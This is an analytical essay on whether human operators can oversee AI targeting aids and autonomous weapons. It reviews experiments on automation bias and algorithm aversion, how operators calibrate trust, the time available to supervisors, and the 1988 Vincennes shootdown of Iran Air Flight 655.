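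Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces. The briefing warned trainees that some of the labels were wrong. The labels identified objects without recommending what to do about them, so they were a weaker form of advice than a target nomination.

The labels made no statistically significant difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller results. The researchers first showed clear footage to 54 trainees. Suspecting that the scenes were too easy to read for labels to matter, they then blurred and darkened the clips for another 27.

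| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label | All clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear footage, 54 trainees | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| Blurred footage, 27 trainees | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 69.4% |

(The paper assigns the figures for each type of label to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average exactly to the totals for all clips.)

The second round was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In one of its models, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

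Although the labels misled nobody, the trainees still made many mistakes. The model for clear footage estimates that, when the label was wrong and the stranger wore military clothing, trainees decided correctly 94% of the time if the stranger held a rifle but 32% if the stranger held a camera. In the other 68% of camera cases, they shot the stranger. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the camera's unusual shape caused the confusion. A correct label ought to prevent this kind of error, but correct labels brought no measurable improvement overall. The analysis did not test whether labels helped more in the camera clips than in the others.

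Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. They report that, with clear footage, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. But if half the clips showed a threat, as the balanced design implies, those rates would average 82.5%, and the trainees scored 77.6%. The figures match that score if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct, and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot. On that reading, trainees shot a harmless person in just over 40% of the clear clips that showed one, and in about half of the blurred ones. They were also overwhelmingly confident in their wrong decisions, and more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear.

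Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning about errors led trainees to disregard the labels. They also point to people's general preference for what they see themselves over information from an unfamiliar tool. If either of these explains why the labels had no effect, some trainees were rejecting help they needed.

### When the evidence has gone

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people had only their memory to check a machine's advice against. In a simulation of drone warfare, 135 people from a university took part in a laboratory and 423 more took part online. In each of 12 rounds, eight grey images flashed by for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

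After the participant gave a first answer, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants had unlimited time to deliberate. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. The researchers did not tell participants that the robot's advice was random or whether any answer was right.

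When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot disagreed at random with people who were usually right, so it contradicted more correct answers than wrong ones, and deferring to it introduced more errors than it corrected.

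The laboratory robot was a humanoid with facial expressions, unlike targeting software, but its appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a camera-equipped machine that showed its verdict in a text box. They deferred most when unsure of themselves. Online participants who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 67 out of 100, compared with 50 for those who changed it. On a five-point scale, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 and their own at 2.85.

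Someone who half remembers a symbol can reasonably follow a machine that they believe has processed the same images. The strategy failed here because the machine's advice was useless and participants had almost no way to tell. Their only clue was that it disagreed with them half the time, since a competent adviser would not disagree that often with someone who was usually right. Holbrook and colleagues also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred to a person just as readily.

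### When the decision is whether to strike

Identifying aircraft or remembering symbols is very different from approving an air strike. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to testing that decision in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They replicated the interface and functions of an AI targeting system that armed forces use, and tested the replica in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project's description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, outlines a survey experiment in which participants assess intelligence on a target from either AI or human analysts.

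The personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the gap was widest where collateral damage would be high, and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explanations led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

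Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a time limit or a wrong recommendation. Researchers can test whether people catch a system's mistakes by deliberately inserting wrong nominations, called seeded errors. If the Israeli experiments had no seeded errors, they can show that people treat software and analysts differently, but not whether anyone would notice a bad target.

A preference for human sources is also weak evidence of how closely people examine advice from either source. Suppose that personnel approved 95% of strikes when an analyst recommended them and 88% of identical strikes when software did. The software would have the higher override rate (the share of a system's proposals that people reject). But an operator who approved 88% of nominations could still let nearly every error through by rejecting sound nominations instead. More information closed the gap, but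 for the same reason, this is good news only if the software's recommendations deserved the extra trust.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | What they could see for themselves | Time | Errors in the advice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 young civilians | A picture of the aircraft | 10 or 7 seconds | About half the advice wrong; some advisers "still undergoing testing" | Wrong advice changed answers in 8.3% of cases for cadets, 18.2% for civilians |
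| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | The stranger and the object, on video | Clips of about 20 seconds | Some labels wrong; briefing warned of it | No significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence on the target | None reported | None reported | Less approval for the software's targets than for analysts' |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | Symbols that vanished after 0.65 seconds | No limit on deliberation | Random advice; robot called itself fallible | Answers reversed in 58% and 67% of disagreements |

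The studies differ most clearly in what people could check the machine's advice against. A cadet could match the wings and tail to a description, and an Australian trainee could look at the stranger's hands. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds, in which a feature was hidden, from their error rates because a person might have no way to verify the advice. Their figures therefore describe soldiers in favourable conditions. A staff officer reviewing a nomination that software has assembled from phone records and intercepts may be no better able to check it than Holbrook's participants were to check the advice they received.

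Expertise probably matters too, but raw skill does not explain the gap. Holbrook's laboratory participants were right 72% of the time before the robot gave advice, not far below the cadets' 77% in practice, yet they deferred far more often. The two groups also differed in how confident they were. Confidence protects against bad advice only to the extent that it matches accuracy, and the Australian trainees stayed highly confident even when they were wrong, though generally less than when they were right.

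Warnings about error do not explain the pattern. The Australians heard that labels could be wrong and ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants heard much the same from the robot itself and followed its advice anyway. High stakes did not consistently prevent deference either. The Israeli personnel grew warier of software as the expected civilian harm rose, but a reminder about dead children did not stop Holbrook's civilian participants from deferring to a robot whose advice was random. They were, however, less willing to change an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

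These studies gave different tasks to different people. To separate the causes, an experiment would have to give soldiers and civilians the same task, showing the evidence to some of each group and hiding it from the rest.

### The argument that operators will rubber-stamp

Critics of military AI often predict that human approval will become a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars including Dorsey and Bo (2025, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*) for the warning that operators could turn from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a system's output. Critics raised the worry again at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, saying that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Shereshevsky objects that scholars have repeated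 the prediction so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

The prediction combines several claims, and the experiments bear on them unequally:

1. People tend to adopt a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.
2. The gravity of killing does not make them careful enough to counteract this.
3. Military training does not cure it.
4. Approving costs an operator less than refusing.
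5. Long lists, haste and fatigue wear away whatever scrutiny remains.

Holbrook's participants adopted wrong recommendations and the cadets mostly did not, so people defer to bad advice under some conditions but not all. The Australian results are further evidence against a general tendency to defer, at least when the advice is a label on a scene that the operator can see. But operators may be less resistant in service than these experiments suggest, because the advice in the experiments was so bad. In the American test the machine was wrong about half the time. A fielded system might be wrong twice in a hundred nominations, and its operators would have watched it succeed for months. In a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy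 varies. None of the four experiments gave participants a long run of good advice before giving them bad advice.

In the Israeli experiments, distrust of the software rose with the expected harm, which suggests that people are more careful when decisions are grave. This evidence is weaker than it looks if no participant faced a wrong target. Holbrook's results point the other way, although participants knew that the missiles were simulated and would kill no one.

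The West Point study provides the only direct comparison of soldiers with civilians, and it undermines the pessimistic claim about training. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. But they were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and officers who have trusted a particular system for years might behave differently. The Australian and Israeli studies had no civilian group, so they cannot show the effect of military experience.

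None of the four experiments tested whether approving a machine's recommendation carries less personal risk than refusing it. Participants had no superior waiting for targets and no career to protect. One possibility is that operators follow a machine so that less of the blame falls on them. Dobos and colleagues call this moral buffering, a way of avoiding guilt by handing over the decision. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy looked for a related effect in survey experiments with three representative US samples, which asked about judges who use algorithms. They found no support for the expected shifts in blame, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. However, a judge has more independence than a junior officer, and the pressure on an officer may come from a commander who wants results rather than from fear of blame.

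These studies also didn't test overload, because no participant made more than a dozen decisions about advice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the hurried checks that journalists reported in Gaza to a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. According to a 2026 Georgia Tech analysis, lax rules of engagement probably mattered more there than automation bias.

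An operator who distrusts the software may still approve everything it proposes, because the rules permit the strike, the commander expects it and the next nomination is already waiting. The dispute over automation bias may therefore settle less than either side supposes. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that instruct personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure, and the operator's sound judgment of the AI's reliability would not make civilians under the strike any safer. The experiments give reason to doubt that people naturally approve whatever a machine recommends, but an army can still make them do so.

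### Weapons that fire unless stopped

All these results come from setups in which a simulated weapon fired only if a person acted, whereas an operator-supervised weapon can fire without anyone acting. If an operator freezes because they cannot tell whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, a weapon in automatic mode will still strike, while one whose software only gives advice will not.

Algorithm aversion therefore offers much less protection when an operator supervises a weapon that will engage unless stopped. The Israeli personnel could act on their doubts by withholding approval, but a supervisor with the same doubts has to order the weapon to stop before it engages. Even if people are unwilling to approve targets chosen by software, they might not interrupt a weapon that has already chosen one.

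A supervisor's typical failure is an error of omission, such as not noticing that the weapon has misclassified an airliner. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not detect such errors, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook's participants also had to answer a direct question in every round, whereas real supervisors may watch a screen for hours with nothing to prompt them.

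People also judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. This should make operators more cautious when a strike needs their approval, because approving is an action. When they only supervise the weapon, it could make them more likely to let it run. A sailor might expect more blame for stopping a gun moments before a missile hits the ship than for letting it shoot down the wrong aircraft. These effects on operators are inferred from research on moral judgment in general, and air-defence crews may learn to think otherwise.

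The American survey and Holbrook's experiments also made people commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, which may make it easier to keep that answer when the machine disagrees. The supervisor of a weapon usually sees the machine's classification first, as do many people who review nominations from decision-support software. The findings may therefore not fully apply even to advice in the field.

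Air-defence crews have erred both by deferring to machines and by overruling them. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings played a part. A volunteer working alone at a screen in an experiment has no such practice to follow. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

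People resist a machine's errors better when they have evidence of their own, and of the findings, this is the most likely to carry over to supervised weapons. A supervisor whose screen shows only the weapon's classification of a target has nothing to compare it with. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva draft requires the screen to show more.

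## Whether operators can know when the machine is likely to be wrong

Operators who can see a target for themselves will sometimes disagree with the machine, and must then decide whether they or the machine is more likely to be wrong. To decide, they need to know how reliable the machine is in the current conditions. The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva draft both assume that testing and training can give people this knowledge.

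### When deferring makes sense

Suppose an operator and a target-recognition program each judge whether vehicles are military or civilian. The operator is right 80% of the time. The program is right 95% of the time in the desert, where its developers tested it, but 70% of the time in a town where nobody has tested it. Assume that each is as likely to mistake a military vehicle for a civilian one as the reverse, and that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to misjudge a vehicle that the program has misjudged than any other.

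| Per 1,000 vehicles | Desert | Town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the program is right | 190 | 140 |
| Only the operator is right | 40 | 240 |
| Disagreements | 230 | 380 |
| Share of disagreements in which the program is right | 83% | 37% |

In the desert, the operator gets 200 vehicles wrong, and the program gets 95% of those, or 190, right. The other counts are calculated the same way. An operator who always defers to the program when they disagree gains 190 correct answers and loses 40 in the desert, but gains 140 and loses 240 in the town.

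More generally, if the program is right with probability *s* and the operator with probability *h*, only the program is right in *s*(1 − *h*) of cases and only the operator in *h*(1 − *s*). The program is therefore right in most disagreements whenever *s* is greater than *h*. Operators don't need to know the program's exact accuracy, only whether it is higher than their own where they are operating. But they need to know how accurate they are themselves, and the Australian trainee officers were highly confident even when they were wrong.

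If half the vehicles are in the desert and half in the town, an operator who always defers to the machine is right 82.5% of the time, and one who never defers is right 80% of the time. One who defers only in the desert is right 87.5% of the time, so the operator's judgment adds most to accuracy when they can tell which situation they are in.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not. If military and civilian vehicles are equally common, even in the desert 17% of the vehicles that the program labels military and the operator labels civilian are civilian. Deferring to the program produces the most correct labels, but a commander could reasonably refuse to fire at those odds. The assumption that the program and the operator err independently is also optimistic. Dust or a good decoy can cause both to make the same mistake, and because they then agree, nothing prompts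 a second look.

Operators also need to know which kind of error a system tends to make. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a simulated drone-monitoring task with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to miss dangers or to raise false alarms. People acted on its alerts more often when it was prone to misses, and relied more on its silence when it was prone to false alarms. This makes sense, because alerts deserve attention when false alarms are rare. An operator must therefore learn at least two error rates, and moving the system from desert to town may change them differently.

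### Why combat is a poor teacher

To learn when a machine is likely to be wrong, people have to find out whether its advice was right. After a strike, analysts may be able to confirm that a building collapsed but not who was inside, so a wrong target can be recorded as a success. Operators who reject a target the machine nominated usually learn even less, because nobody strikes it and often nobody investigates it further. An operator who rejects too many sound nominations may therefore never find out.

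Good systems also err too rarely for a crew to learn much from their errors. Software that is right only 90% of the time would still identify 20 targets in a row correctly about one time in eight, and a crew that saw such a run in a new town might conclude that the software works there. Software that is right 97% of the time would identify 100 in a row correctly about one time in 20.

The system's reliability keeps changing. Weather and terrain alter what sensors pick up, and enemies improve their camouflage. A software update can remove errors that operators have learned to expect and introduce others, so their long experience with the old version may mislead them.

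Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large an unannounced drop in an automated aid's reliability has to be before people report it. Sixty people used an aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each run they got used to the aid, usually over 60 trials, then did 100 more in which they verified its outputs and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its reliability had fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points in some runs and had not changed in others. The drop had to be about 4.6 points for half the participants to report it by the end of the run if the aid had started at 90% reliability, and 2.5 points if it had started at 75%.

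False reports account for part of the gap, so not all of it is evidence that people are worse at noticing when a better system deteriorates. In the fitted model, when reliability had not changed, a typical participant would still report a drop 31% of the time with the 75% aid and 9% of the time with the 90% aid. People who began with the better aid were more reluctant to report a small drop and less likely to report one that had not happened.

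After only 20 trials, the drop had to be 16 to 18 points for people to notice it, although this is an extrapolation because the experiment included no drop larger than 10 points. The fall from 95% to 70% in the vehicle example is larger, so most people would probably notice it within 20 verified outputs. That would be quick enough for inspecting phones, but if a crew were approving strikes, about six of those 20 nominations would already have been wrong, and the crew would have noticed the drop only if somebody had promptly established which ones.

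When feedback comes late, people may also learn the wrong lesson from it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 video-game players command a carrier group in a simulated naval battle. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to send on the attack. The players changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the loss. They could see both sides' scores throughout, which is better feedback than a staff officer gets from a damage report days after a strike. However, they were not trained officers and played only six test games each.

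### Why a reliable machine's failures are hard to catch

Checking takes attention, and the more accurate the machine, the less often a check finds an error. Suppose it takes a minute to check a target nomination. If the software errs twice in 100 nominations, an operator who checks them all finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If it errs once in 1,000, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours on average. An operator with other work to do has good reason to check less, and this will seem justified until an error gets through.

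*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not prevent it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe two further causes from earlier research. People trust a system more when it is more accurate, which makes them less critical, and they are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify.

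Operators' expectations also affect how they interpret apparent errors. A sailor who has watched a system classify a thousand contacts correctly may reasonably suspect a flaw in the picture when one classification looks odd. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that their participants were reluctant to report small drops in reliability because people tend to attribute early errors to chance after a reliable start.

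A more reliable weapon can be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If a program errs ten times in 100 and the operator catches seven of the errors, three get through, whereas a program that errs twice lets through only two even if the operator catches neither. But the reliability paradox does undermine the idea that the operator is a dependable backup. By improving its software, a defence ministry may reduce wrongful strikes while leaving the operator with almost no part in preventing the rest.

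### How army aviators used automation of different quality

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether trained personnel adjust their behaviour to a machine's reliability. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 active-duty aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. On a simulator, the aviators had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, on their own initiative or when a dip in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was about 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and about 90% reliable in the other two.

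The aviators used the automation at similar rates in both conditions, but the type of task made more difference. Without being prompted, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in the system they had just used. Those with a stronger general tendency gave higher ratings, but neither measure predicted how much they used the automation. A commander who surveyed a unit's trust in its equipment would therefore learn little about how much the unit would rely on it.

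Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have regarded both 70% and 90% reliability as good enough. That could be sound judgment, because an aviator handling four tasks at once may do worse by hand than a system that is 70% reliable. Task scores rose by about one point for every 10% increase in automation use, so the study does not demonstrate poor calibration. It also does not firmly establish that aviators ignore reliability, because they had little chance to notice the difference in five minutes, and a modest change in behaviour could easily go undetected in a sample of 17.

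The link with workload may matter more for weapons, although nobody in the study was choosing targets. Operators have reason to want help when they are busy, but they can't tell from how busy they are whether the machine's advice is correct.

### Training, warnings and practice with failures

General education about AI is the easiest remedy for an armed force to provide. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than young civilians, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents this as evidence that such education works. However, Kahn and colleagues did not test whether AI training was the reason. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today.

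*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. The two findings are compatible if education reduces the bias without eliminating it. Policies should then assume that educated operators will make fewer errors, but still some.

Warning operators that the machine can fail may also help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such warnings make people less likely to take on an AI's biases. However, operators can't learn from a general warning where the machine is likely to fail. In the vehicle example, an operator who became equally suspicious in both places would waste effort in the desert and might still check too little in the town.

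Practising with failures can help operators catch the kind of failure they practised with, but not other kinds. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced the aid missing faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group monitored the alarms better and made fewer errors of omission, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis.

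Experiencing failures prepared people better than being told about them, but only for the kinds of failure they had practised. A crew trained with a sensor that overlooks ambulances may not be prepared for one that labels them as rocket launchers. Trainers therefore need a catalogue of failures, but they can include only those that testers have already found, and an enemy will look for others.

The timing of failures in training also matters. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that a system's failures influence people more strongly than its successes. A few failures in a simulator might therefore offset months of smooth operation, although too many could produce algorithm aversion. Parakh and Feigh cite an earlier experiment in which people who first saw an AI give a correct suggestion relied on it more than people who first saw a wrong one. Training meant to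 prevent over-reliance could therefore encourage it by opening with a flawless demonstration.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Software can display how confident it is in each classification. If the program in the vehicle example showed 95% in the desert and 70% in the town, operators would know when to prefer their own judgment. People generally follow advice more readily when it comes with a high confidence score. But software can still show high confidence in conditions its developers did not prepare it for. If the program still showed 95% in the town, the score would encourage operators to defer to it when they should rely on their own judgment.

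A displayed confidence score may not be an estimate of accuracy. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, half the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The researchers calculated it from the probability that the AI's policy would select that action, but a badly trained policy can assign a high probability to a bad move. Before operators rely on such a score, testers should check how often nominations scored at 90% are correct, separately for each environment in which the weapon will operate.

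Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to make decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

Visual explanations do not seem to solve the problem either. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed experiments with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the software. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, but the features of the explanations had surprisingly little impact. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when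 visual explanations accompanied them.

Supporting evidence can make people accept good and bad advice alike. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model, and the model's help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When doctors judged that a source supported the model's answer, those who had been wrong adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But those who had been right resisted its wrong advice only 35% of the time when they saw such support, compared with 92% otherwise. Some doctors may have seen support because the advice had already convinced them.

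If operators responded to a program's explanations as these doctors responded to supporting sources, explanations would raise the number of disagreements resolved correctly from 101 to 160 out of 230 in the desert, but lower it from 268 to 192 out of 380 in the town. Soldiers may not behave like doctors, but any feature that makes right and wrong advice alike more persuasive will do harm where the advice is wrong often enough.

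Romeo and Conti favour designs that prompt people to verify recommendations independently, because putting more effort into checking has made people less complacent about wrong ones. When a system nominates a target, the screen could show the original video and intercepts beside the system's label, including anything that conflicts with it.

### Deciding before the advice appears

An interface could also require operators to record their own classification before it reveals the machine's. The machine's answer then cannot influence their initial classification, and every disagreement gives the crew a clue that does not depend on damage assessment. In the vehicle example, the operator and the program disagree on 23% of vehicles in the desert and 38% in the town. For every 50 vehicles, the crew would see about 19 disagreements instead of 11 or 12, so they could suspect that something had changed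 without knowing which answers were right.

The crew would not know what had changed, however. Disagreements would become just as common if the program's accuracy stayed at 95% and the operator's fell to 63%, perhaps through exhaustion. In that case the operator should defer to the program more. A rise in disagreements is therefore a good reason to pause and investigate, but the crew cannot use it alone to decide whether to trust the program or the operator.

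There is little evidence that answering first improves decisions. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion for doctors. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Answering first also takes time, so it suits reviewing a target list better than defending a ship.

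### Calibration as an institution's job

Armed forces can help operators judge when to rely on a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But armed forces have unusual control over how their members use equipment, through testing, doctrine and training. Kahn gives the example of the US Navy, which has decided in advance that F/A-18 pilots should defer to the flight computer during a catapult launch. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer handles the launch more safely.

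Under a similar rule, a crew might accept most classifications in open desert and examine every one in a town. Testers can measure reliability in each setting over thousands of trials, which no crew could do in combat. These measurements seem to help operators. In an experiment with simulated drones, people who knew how often the target-recognition software was right used it more appropriately and performed better. But rules are harder to write for attacks than for catapult launches because the enemy tries to create conditions that the testers did not foresee, and someone has to notice when the measurements no longer apply.

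The US armed forces are probably not doing this for their newest tools. In March 2026, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep AI users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official who had worked to deploy AI in combat settings suggested that the pace and urgency of deployment might be the reason. The official also guessed that the companies had at most one or two people on site to help everyday users.

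The article is about language models, not weapons that select targets themselves, and the Pentagon may monitor users without publicising it. The aviator study shows that at least one Army laboratory is investigating how personnel rely on automation, but in a simulator. Washington Technology reported that military planners were using Anthropic's models, and that an Anthropic official said the company's main worry was that it had not validated that its model could reliably compile target lists. Unless the armed forces have measured that reliability themselves, the people reviewing those lists have no figure to go by.

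## Whether a supervisor can judge an engagement in seconds

A supervisor who knows how often a weapon makes mistakes still needs time to work out whether it is making one now. Armed forces have used autonomous weapons longest in air and missile defence, and official investigators have examined several fatal mistakes there in detail. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had a few minutes to decide. A Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about one minute, and many engagements allow less.

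### A time budget

Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 km away, approaching at 1 km per second, and the defenders must launch an interceptor before it comes within 25 km. That gives them 35 seconds. If the radar and its software need 10 seconds to form a reliable track, the supervisor has 25 seconds to judge the engagement.

A supervisor has to complete several tasks in that time. For Patriot crews, these include verifying the launch, the expected point of impact and the target's identity, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The times below are assumptions for a trained person who is already watching the screen.

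| Task | Assumed time |
| --- | --- |
| Notice the alert and find the track | 3 seconds |
| Check that the track is a real object and that its speed, height and course fit the weapon's label | 5 seconds |
| Check where it is heading and what it threatens | 3 seconds |
| Query its transponder and read the reply | 3 seconds |
| Ask another unit whether a friendly or civilian aircraft is there | 10 seconds |
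| Decide | 3 seconds |
| Order the weapon to hold fire, and wait for it to respond | 2 seconds |

The checks take 29 seconds in total, four more than the supervisor has. A hurried supervisor will probably skip the call to another unit, because that saves ten seconds. But the call is the only one of these checks that does not depend on the weapon's own equipment. Without it, the supervisor can still notice when a label contradicts the data on the screen, but cannot tell when the data are wrong.

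In automatic mode, a weapon might also fire well before the last possible moment, which would leave the supervisor less time to object. Being able to abort the interceptor in flight would restore some of that time. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot operators can do this. If the interceptor in the example also flies at 1 km per second and launches when the missile is 25 km away, the two meet after 12.5 seconds. A supervisor who mistakenly aborts during those seconds will have little time for a second shot.

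Slow targets don't always allow more time, because defenders may detect them later. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second gives them 80 seconds if they see it at 5 km and must fire by the time it reaches 1 km. If it appears from behind a hill at 1.5 km, they have 10 seconds.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing some 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system. The captain turned the firing key, and Aegis did not choose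 the target, so the case concerns people using a machine's information under pressure rather than supervising an autonomous weapon.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transponder | Only Mode III, code 6760 | A brief Mode II signal, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
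| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing; 445 knots in the later report |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide civil air corridor, just over 3 miles off its centre | Veering off into an attack position |

The Mode II signal probably came from another aircraft. The identification operator selected the airliner on the console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which the console picked up replies stayed over the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship.

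The investigation did not find a satisfactory explanation for the reports of a descent. A petty officer convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 repeatedly called out a falling altitude, shouting towards the end. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking them, although a glance at the console in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The figure of 7,800 feet may have come from a later moment, because one crew member who remembered it was recalling the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

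Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgment. This contradicts the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. A crew member had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off. The recorded data fitted an airliner but did not prove that it was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil routes. The crew discounted or misread correct data, but Aegis had made no identification for them to overrule, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

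Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The captain relied on what people told him. His large screen was showing the gunboats, and it could not show altitude in real time anyway. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books fell off desks. He also practised "command by negation", under which trusted subordinates act unless the commander stops them, so he was supervising people much as an operator supervises an automatic weapon.

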